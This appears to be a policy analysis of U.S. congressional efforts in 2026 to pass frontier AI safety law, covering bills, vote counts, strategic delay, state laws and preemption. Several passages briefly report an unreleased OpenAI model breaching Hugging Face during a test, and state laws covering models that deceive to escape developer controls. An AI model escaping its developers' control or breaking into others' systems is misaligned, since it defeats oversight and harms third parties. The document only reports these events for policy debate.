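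The most expensive provision, Section 404, requires companies to assess their internal financial controls and outside auditors to check the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that the companies' own work would cost each of them about $91,000 a year on average. A survey of 217 mostly large companies soon put the total first-year cost per company above $4 million. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the official estimate left out auditors' fees and included small companies, but almost everyone agrees that the government had badly underestimated the cost. Regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for small companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

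In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found that the law and the institutions it created had survived almost intact and that costs had fallen. Financial reports seemed to have improved, but researchers could not firmly credit the act for this, nor could they tell whether its benefits had exceeded its costs.

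The objection to legislating in alarm is partly right about Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress misjudged an expensive provision and took eight years to exempt small companies permanently. But the Senate committee had held hearings and approved its text before WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts, so that scandal mainly sped up an existing bill. Congress relaxed the law when it returned to it, so members who support a weak AI law as a first step should not assume that the second step will be stricter.

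The AI Kill Switch Act is a better example of hurried drafting. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. A committee could fix that with an amendment, but Congress often skips the committee stage when it legislates in a hurry.

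### September 2026

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September, seven weeks after Congress learned of the Hugging Face breach. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes his warning that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days of his resignation, dozens of members were promoting proposals. The resignation had a more visible effect on Congress than the breach, although it harmed nobody and so was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. One communications adviser told reporters that most politicians had never heard directly from an AI researcher.

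On September 9, the day of Lehane's essay, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. People who want a law often plan when to push for it, so coordination would not have been unusual, and it would have little bearing on whether his warning was correct.

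The draft by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune seemed the most promising route. On September 10, Gold reported that unnamed sources considered it the only viable option before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week. "It's clear we need to act now and not wait," Klobuchar said.

Liccardo's letter to Johnson followed on September 11. Fellow Democrats George Whitesides, Trahan and Lieu also signed it, according to NBC Palm Springs' *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026). They worried about large cyberattacks and AI's possible use in making biological or chemical weapons. They accepted that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI but not about whether Congress had to act, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). This leaves out the hard part, which is deciding how to regulate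 AI. Congress has to do that before it can act, because it can vote only on a particular text.

The next day Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on the speed of AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. But Johnson said on September 15 that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that they "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." He added that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

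Trump had called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and posted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His second point is an argument against urgency, since delaying new powers would do little harm if existing ones were enough. But prosecutors usually act after a crime, and the Commerce Department's improvised use of export controls against Anthropic in June had shown how poorly existing powers could fit the problem.

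Johnson and Trump were obstacles, and Roll Call also found that no bill had enough support to pass. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect any proposal to be ready for a vote in the few days left. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the Senate negotiations and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

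Ten House members from both parties tried again in a letter released on September 16. They called the recent incidents "warning shots", FedScoop reported, and cautioned that Congress might not get another. That afternoon, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to move faster than any committee could by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects.

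Kennedy's bill would have required every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company. He had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill was impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, he argued that his own bill was imperfect but that lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts".

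Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but that Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

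Within a few minutes, the two men had made the main arguments for acting and for waiting. Paul's example was a fair complaint about a broadly worded duty, and an amendment limiting the bill to frontier models would have resolved it. A single objection defeats such a request, so the outcome does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

Johnson canceled the House votes planned for September 17, so the recess began a day early. House leaders had already dropped two weeks of work in late September to give members more time to campaign. After the resignation that alarmed Congress, the House met for only about three days before leaving until November 9. The Senate talks lasted a little longer, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 29 it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.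 Company leaders signed a voluntary accord with Trump the same day.

Attention was high in September, but the third premise was false because Congress had many proposals and no agreed text. Negotiators had not published the only draft that insiders thought could pass, and the most detailed public bill, the FRONTIER Act, had divided safety advocates because of its effect on state laws. More time in session might have produced an agreement, but keeping the House in Washington for another week would probably not have been enough.

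### The election and the lame-duck session

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats on November 3, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This gave them less reason to compromise before January, but some still wanted to act sooner. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on November 18, said Congress could pass his kill switch bill in the lame-duck session.

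Instead, the number of competing proposals grew. Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. On November 10 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. Each review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

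Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her outline of November 19 would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. The rewrite may have made the bill easier for Democrats to support in January, but it made a bipartisan vote in December less likely. In November, Cruz was hoping for agreement on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

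Congress did pass or advance other AI measures during those weeks.

| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting law | Makes new data centers plan for the electricity they need | Signed December 3 |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them | Cleared for the defense bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lets the government order a shutdown after certain incidents | In committee in late November |
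| FRONTIER Act | Requires safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | In committee, with its sponsor rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Requires government review before release | Referred to two committees |

*Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the permitting law requires new data centers to pay for any extra electricity demand they create or build their own supply. The law shows that a lame-duck Congress and this president could agree on a rule for the AI industry. But Trump also wanted the rest of the law, which speeds up construction.

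Chip exports are the closest comparison for frontier safety because both concern national security and both worried members of both parties. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. In November, a scandal gave Congress a focusing event. It concerned the ties of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former executive of a customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Johnson and Jeffries both backed adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. All three of Kingdon's conditions were in place just as a scheduled window was opening.

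A measure also needs the approval of the relevant committee chairs to get into the final defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last approval the three chip bills needed was from Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, who gave it on December 3. Negotiators had not yet released the defense bill's text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

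Eastland's account of what the leaders had approved includes no frontier safety measure. Senators had earlier tried to add an AI exemption from antitrust law to the defense bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Such an exemption could let competing laboratories agree to slow down without breaking competition law, but it would not impose any safety duties on them. Eastland does not list it either. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) treated safety rules as a task for the Congress that would meet in January.

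### Did attention fade?

The premise that attention fades fit poorly with events in its first three months. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state ballot measures restricting data centers. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus in November, and AP found that the sense of urgency in Congress grew in the first week of December.

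The exit polls are weaker evidence of concern about extreme risk. Someone who voted against a data center because of electricity prices may have no opinion about loss of control of a frontier model. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, but that data centers were not their most important issue. Other results from the same exit polls, in a separate report (CBS News, 2026), suggest that the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump did most to decide the election. Democrats could fairly claim that voters wanted action on AI, but not that voters had chosen a particular frontier bill or a date for it.

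Exit polls also record opinion only once. To measure whether attention was fading, pollsters would have to ask the same question repeatedly, preferably about extreme risk alone. Even then, a decline between September and December would be weak evidence about attention in 2028. The changes Downs described can take years, and AI companies will keep releasing models and disclosing incidents, any of which could renew public interest.

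Members did change focus, though. In September they mostly talked about rogue agents and human extinction. By early December they were questioning Huang about exports, and the measures closest to becoming law dealt with chips and electricity. Interest in AI as a whole can therefore stay high while Congress spends its limited time on the AI issues where members already agree. That is a more plausible danger for frontier safety legislation than the public forgetting about AI.

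Recent legislation on chip exports also weakens the claim that a missed chance is gone for good. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded negotiators to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defense bill. A year later its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, was close to enacting tougher limits. Supporters of the chip bills had used the extra year to get a bill through committee with almost no opposition, so they were ready when the scandal broke. But they could not have planned for the scandal, and supporters of a frontier AI law cannot count on a similar event.

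## What a later Congress could pass

In the worked example, the case for waiting depended heavily on *r*, the chance that a later Congress acts on a real risk. The November election gave better evidence about *r*. Democrats will control both chambers of the 120th Congress, and many of them want an AI law, but until January 2029 President Trump can veto any bill they pass.

### The votes in the 120th Congress

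Democrats had won the Senate 56 to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173, according to Lau and colleagues' December 1 count. The arithmetic below assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes for the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
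| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The House figure for an override could fall to 28 if Democrats also took the three remaining seats. In the Senate, each Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans the party needs.

At least four Republican senators have backed proposals, but not the same one. Josh Hawley sponsored a testing bill, John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a kill switch, and John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Amy Klobuchar in September. Democrats would have to unite all four behind one of these three proposals or a new one.

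Eleven is much harder, partly because a member who votes for a bill may not vote to override the president's veto of it. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's veto of a Colorado water bill that both chambers had passed without opposition. Congress did override him in the last weeks of his first term, when he had already lost re-election. He had vetoed the defense authorization bill, partly because it left internet companies' legal protections in place.

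The permitting law of December 2026 is an example of a bipartisan deal. According to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026), it passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33, with 14 Democrats and one independent joining most Republicans, and the House by 249 to 176. Both votes fell short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which would have been 64 of the 95 senators and 284 of the 425 representatives who voted. The sponsors did not need an override because Trump wanted the bill.

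Democrats could also use their 56 votes to lower the 60-vote threshold, as each party has done for nominations. That would achieve little before 2029, because Trump could still veto a bill that Democrats passed alone. A frontier AI law in the 120th Congress therefore almost certainly needs Trump's signature, unless a crisis turns many Republicans against him.

### Why a party may prefer to wait

A party that expects to gain seats may use strategic delay, turning down a compromise in the hope of a better law later. In the earlier example, a law prevents 10 percent of the harm now but rules out a later one that would prevent 20 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that a real risk strikes before the later law can pass, a senator should hold out only if that law otherwise has more than a 62.5 percent chance of passing.

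Negotiations can also stall when neither side expects an election to help it. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen, explains how with a model of governments that leave a budget crisis unresolved for years. Two groups both want the crisis to end, but the group that gives in first will pay the larger share of the taxes. Each knows how much the crisis hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts the other, so each holds out in the hope that the other is hurt more. As months pass without a concession, each learns that the crisis hurts the other less than it had hoped, until the group that is hurt more gives in. Both would have been better off reaching the same settlement on the first day. The delay tends to be longer when the tax burden is more unequal, and neither group would have a reason to wait if they had to share it equally.

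Economists call this a war of attrition. In the AI dispute, the question of whether federal law should override state law could be the equivalent of the unequal tax. Suppose Democrats value a frontier law that overrides state laws at 100 and one that leaves them alone at 160, and lose 3 for each month without any law. Holding out for another month is worthwhile if Republicans have more than a 5 percent chance of giving in during that month, because 5 percent of the extra 60 is 3. Republicans with the opposite preference could reason the same way. If the monthly loss rose to 12, the chance would have to exceed 20 percent, and one side would probably settle sooner.

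The model fits Congress imperfectly. Negotiators would suffer only a small part of the harm if a delay led to a catastrophe, so they may hold out longer than the public would want. Some Republicans are also content with no federal law, so they lose nothing from a month of deadlock and have no reason to concede, however long Democrats wait.

News coverage from September 2026 gives only partial evidence of strategic delay. WBOI reported that Democrats appeared ready to wait for an election they expected to win. But 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel the recess, and Sam Liccardo, who organized the request, wanted to pass a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Liccardo as saying, "We need to get Jay's legislation done." Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined AI package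 could get a floor vote in December.

House Democrats had little power to delay bills because Republicans decided which ones came to the floor. Senate Democrats had more because Republicans needed some of their votes. They used that power against a bill that told state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The House had passed it 417 to 3, but Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57-to-43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A party might block a bill because it is planning a stronger version for January, or simply because it thinks the bill is too weak.

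After the election, Democrats had a clearer incentive to wait. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, said they could push for stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting concessions negotiated in the old Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The prospect of winning probably made Democrats less willing to compromise. There is much less evidence that they stopped a frontier bill that would otherwise have become law, since Johnson and Trump were opposed.

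### The FRONTIER Act before and after the election

When the bill was new, its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that Congress had to act before the next major incident. "We're in a race against the clock right now," she said. On November 19, sixteen days after the election, she published an outline of a stronger version, with the bill's text still to come.

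| Subject | July text | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Bars states from adding duties of the same kind | Leaves more protective state laws in force |
| Inadequate safeguards | Lets the government restrict a model once catastrophic risk is imminent | Also lets officials order a developer to correct its safeguards |
| Outside evaluation | Audits and assessments by licensed organizations | Expands independent verification |
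| Incident reports | Within 72 hours for critical safety incidents | Wider reporting |
| AI systems that help build new models | No separate duties | Disclosure and audits |
| Republican co-author | Obernolte | Had not agreed to the changes |

The power to order corrections may matter most. Suppose an assessor finds that a company's model weights would be easy to steal, but nobody is about to steal them. Under the July text, the danger would probably not count as imminent, so the emergency power would not apply. The outline would let an official order the company to fix its security.

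Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, had asked for such a power when it welcomed the July bill. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues more generally, in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), that outside testers cannot change what a company does unless the government also has other tools. The value of expanded verification is harder to judge. More evaluations would help less if companies could choose lenient evaluators, so much depends on how the final text requires evaluators to be selected and paid.

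These changes show that waiting can improve a bill, though hardly in the way that option value theory describes. Critics had already identified the main weaknesses in July. ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, objected to the override of state law and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Between July and November, Trahan gained bargaining power as well as information. A party that had lost the election could have had the same information and still had to accept the July terms.

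That meant losing Republican support, or at least the best evidence of it. Three of the six original sponsors were Republicans, and Obernolte's support made it more plausible that four Republican senators might follow. If Trahan goes ahead without him, as Lau and colleagues report she may, a House with 259 Democrats could pass the new version easily, but it would reach the Senate as a Democratic bill.

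Letting stricter state laws survive also means Democrats can't trade preemption for industry support. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and companies that operate nationwide want the same rules everywhere. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told a panel on December 1 that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. If a federal law leaves California, New York and Illinois free to demand more, industry has less reason to lobby Trump to sign it.

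Not all Republicans want to override the states, though. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June 2026. Trahan's change could therefore win some Republicans and lose others, and nobody will know the net effect until there is a vote.

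It is also easy to overstate what Democrats gave up. If the July text had only a one-in-five chance of passing in the lame-duck session, insisting on a better version gave up only a one-in-five chance of whatever protection the law would have brought. That loss would still be serious if December 2026 turns out to have been the last good opportunity for years.

### A full agenda without an agreed bill

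Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1, has promised to start on AI in January. His spokeswoman told the Associated Press that he was preparing "comprehensive legislation" with the incoming committee chairs, in a report published by WFTV. But his party's members are working on quite different laws:

- Trahan wants independent evaluation of leading models, and has a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person.
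- Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review.
- Pramila Jayapal of Washington proposes federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval.
- Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence on the first day, MeriTalk reports, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed with her.

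A senator who wants a pause may vote for audits as a start, or may oppose them because she thinks they would give the companies a seal of approval and let Congress drop the subject. If five Democratic senators opposed audits for that reason, the party would need nine Republicans to end debate instead of four. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would be in a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

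Committees will also compete for jurisdiction. Obernolte and Trahan's original 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so they split it into 11 bills plus the FRONTIER Act. The Science Committee approved its 11 bills in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee on AI to consolidate the discussion. Cruz said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", and some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a similar House panel. Schumer has not committed himself. A new committee would need members, staff and an agreed remit, which could take up much of 2027. Select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, so a new one might not bring a vote any sooner.

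Cruz has given Democrats some encouragement by expressing hope for agreement on catastrophic risk. His view carries weight because he chaired the Commerce Committee during the 119th Congress and took part in the most promising Senate talks. But the draft in those talks would have overridden state laws. Cantwell opposes overriding them, and agreeing that the risk is serious does not resolve that dispute.

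Trump's position looks worse for supporters of a law. In February 2026 his administration wrote to Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's state bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration may have objected more to state rules than to the bill's duties, and it sent the letter before the attack on Hugging Face. But after the election Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their bills with the White House framework of March, which covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. None of these topics is extreme risk, so a bill built around them could become law without settling how to regulate frontier AI.

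Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, is more hopeful. He told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate" (*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, Claims Journal, 2026). He also suggested putting AI rules into a must-pass bill. From January Democrats will chair the committees that write those bills, so they can add a provision more easily than they could in 2026. But Trump has shown that he will veto even a defense bill, and Democrats would have to decide whether AI audits were worth delaying military pay or risking a government shutdown. A modest reporting duty seems more likely to survive that bargaining than licensing or the power to stop a model.

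Committee chairs can do some things without Trump's approval. In October, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. In the minority they could only ask, but from January they can issue subpoenas. Hearings could give the 120th Congress better evidence than the 119th had, which would be a benefit of waiting. But they could also replace legislation, especially for members who want to campaign on the issue in 2028.

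These signs suggest that even the 50 percent used for *r* in the worked example is too high for a strong frontier statute in the 120th Congress. A narrow law on incident reports is more likely to pass, because companies, safety advocates and several Republicans already accept the idea.

### Lead time and the 121st Congress

There would be further delay after enactment. The table applies the July text's deadlines to four possible enactment dates, assuming officials take the full 180 days to write the rules and then immediately license the first outside assessor.

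| Enactment | Rules due | Yearly audits begin | Continuing assessments begin, at the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026, in the lame-duck session | June 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 |
| December 2027, in a defense bill | June 2028 | December 2028 | June 2029 |
| December 2028, in the next lame-duck session | June 2029 | December 2029 | June 2030 |
| July 2029, under a new president | January 2030 | July 2030 | January 2031 |

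If Trump signed a law in December 2027, his Commerce Department would write the rules, but his successor's officials would have to enforce them, because the audits would begin only about a month before he left office. Democrats who distrust the administration might see this as a reason to wait for a new president. Waiting would delay the audits by another year and a half, and the emergency power would not exist in the meantime.

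The 121st Congress opens on January 3, 2029, and the new president takes office 17 days later. That president might sign a strong law, or might share Trump's views. A bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and a party last held that many seats for a few months in 2009 and early 2010. A Democratic majority could abolish the threshold if nearly all its members agreed, but a later Republican majority could then repeal the law more easily.

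Strategic delay could also happen again. By early 2028, Democrats may expect to win the presidency and Republicans may expect to win back Congress. If each party thinks the next election will improve its terms, both have a reason to refuse a deal, even though the election can't improve terms for both.

Suppose a Democrat in 2027 thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the president in 2029 will support a stronger law, and the same chance that the Senate will. If the two are independent, the chance that both will is 25 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that serious harm occurs first, the stronger law would arrive in time in 20 percent of cases. A weaker law in 2027 would then be worth accepting if it prevented at least a fifth as much harm as the stronger one, even if it ruled the stronger one out. She would have to subtract from the weaker law's benefit any protection lost because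 it overrode state laws.

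## What protects the public while Congress waits

In the formula for the harm from delay, *R* is the share of the harm that a new federal law would prevent. If other rules already prevent some of that harm, the law adds less and waiting does less harm. In December 2026 the United States had no federal frontier AI statute, but it had state laws, promises by the leading companies, and a president willing to use powers Congress had granted for other purposes.

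### State frontier laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws, which differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and audits.

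| Law | When duties start | Deadline for incident reports | Highest penalty | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | $1 million per violation | Yearly recommendations for updating the law |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Large developers file ownership details with the state |
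| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Independent audits; ownership filings |

California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules of its own. For practical and constitutional reasons, Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise software companies in California as closely as the Commerce Department could.

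These are mostly disclosure laws. A company can comply with a thin framework, as xAI has in California, and state officials have no power comparable to the FRONTIER Act's to suspend a dangerous model.

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the state laws as generally requiring developers to report an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The laws also cover a model that uses deception to escape its developer's controls. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California unless officials treated it as a loss of property or as that kind of deception. The FRONTIER Act would count a loss of control as an incident even if it harmed nobody.

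The Trump administration has also attacked state AI laws without waiting for a new statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them, and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that a law like Colorado's is overridden where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the President nor the commission has authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on the suits against it, so it is unclear how well the administration's theory would hold up. Legislators who count on state law to protect the public in the meantime should allow for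 the chance that a court blocks it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, they agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

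The main advantage of company promises is speed. Companies can act on a promise the day they make it, whereas the FRONTIER Act's audits would begin a year after enactment. A promise can also cover matters that Congress does not yet know how to write into law.

But a company has the least reason to keep its promise when doing so matters most, such as when an auditor's warning would mean holding back a model while a competitor releases one. No federal statute defines what the auditor must examine or who is qualified to audit. The accord also binds only the companies that signed it, and a new developer could build frontier models without joining. Even OpenAI had argued in June, in a proposal for federal law, that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines that proposal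 clause by clause.

The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. That power gave companies a reason to promise little about internet privacy, and it could do the same with AI risk.

### The June order and Fable 5

The executive branch started with a voluntary program to evaluate the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. Trump created the program, which the National Security Agency leads, in an order he signed in early June 2026. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a model.

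Companies can decline to take part in the program. It examines models before public release, so it would probably not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. A later president can also cancel it with a signature, as President Trump canceled President Biden's AI order soon after taking office.

Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on foreign access that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether. A vulnerability had prompted the decision, and people disagreed about how serious it was. Bullock criticized the government for improvising without due process, and he calls the result a de facto licensing regime. He expects that without a frontier AI statute, officials will keep handling serious AI risks case by case, and increasingly as matters of national security. He thinks a statute could make the same decisions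 more effective and more democratically legitimate.

Opponents of a new law can draw the opposite lesson, since the government got the model it wanted off the market without help from Congress. That argument is fair for a released model whose danger depends on who can use it. But export controls do not require a company to report an accident or let officials inspect its tests. They would also be a clumsy way to restrict a model that a company's American staff were running internally.

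The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act shows what a statute would add. An emergency order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. The Secretary of Commerce would have to send Congress a copy within three days and publish any final order, with redactions if necessary. The developer could ask for a hearing, and could sue if officials used any other means to restrict its model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

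That last protection applies only when officials act wholly or substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department said it was worried about foreign access to a sensitive technology, it could still argue that export controls were available. The bill might therefore not have stopped what happened in June.

The statute would also give the power to the same department that improvised in June. It would require the Secretary to explain a decision but would not ensure that the decision was sound. Bullock's argument best supports fair procedure and advance preparation. One episode is weak evidence of how future administrations would behave without a law.

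### Preemption as a decision about time

A federal law could reduce protection before it increases it. If it overrides state laws when the President signs it but its own duties begin a year later, the public has neither set of rules for that year. Preemption can also stop states from passing laws they have not yet considered. Its effect therefore depends on when it starts, how long it lasts and what it covers.

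| Proposal | How long it would bar state laws | State laws it would override | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Ten years | Most laws restricting or regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three years | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Frameworks, incident reports and twice-yearly audits |
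| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b), July 2026 | No end date | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Frameworks, incident reports, audits and emergency orders |
| Floor preemption, November 2026 | Stricter state laws would survive | Laws that protect people less than the federal one | A stronger version of the July duties |

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, after negotiators had offered to shorten it to five years. An attempt to put preemption in that year's defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). All three frontier laws had been enacted by about a year after the Senate vote, but states could not have enforced them until 2035 if the ten-year moratorium had become law.

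The June draft offered a better exchange because developers would have taken on federal duties. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that those duties would have expired after three years, along with the bar on state laws. Developers would have had up to a year to hire their first auditor, so the audits might have run for only two of the three years. The draft also allowed 15 days for most incident reports, five times as long as New York and Illinois allow.

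Lawyers disagreed about how many state laws the draft would displace. DLA Piper thought it could override several, including the three frontier laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said those three would be "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

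Bullock expects courts to give more weight to what a state law does than to how legislators worded it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California said it was regulating sales, but the Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. A court might similarly decide that a state chatbot law regulates development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden part of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have overridden chatbot laws that protect children.

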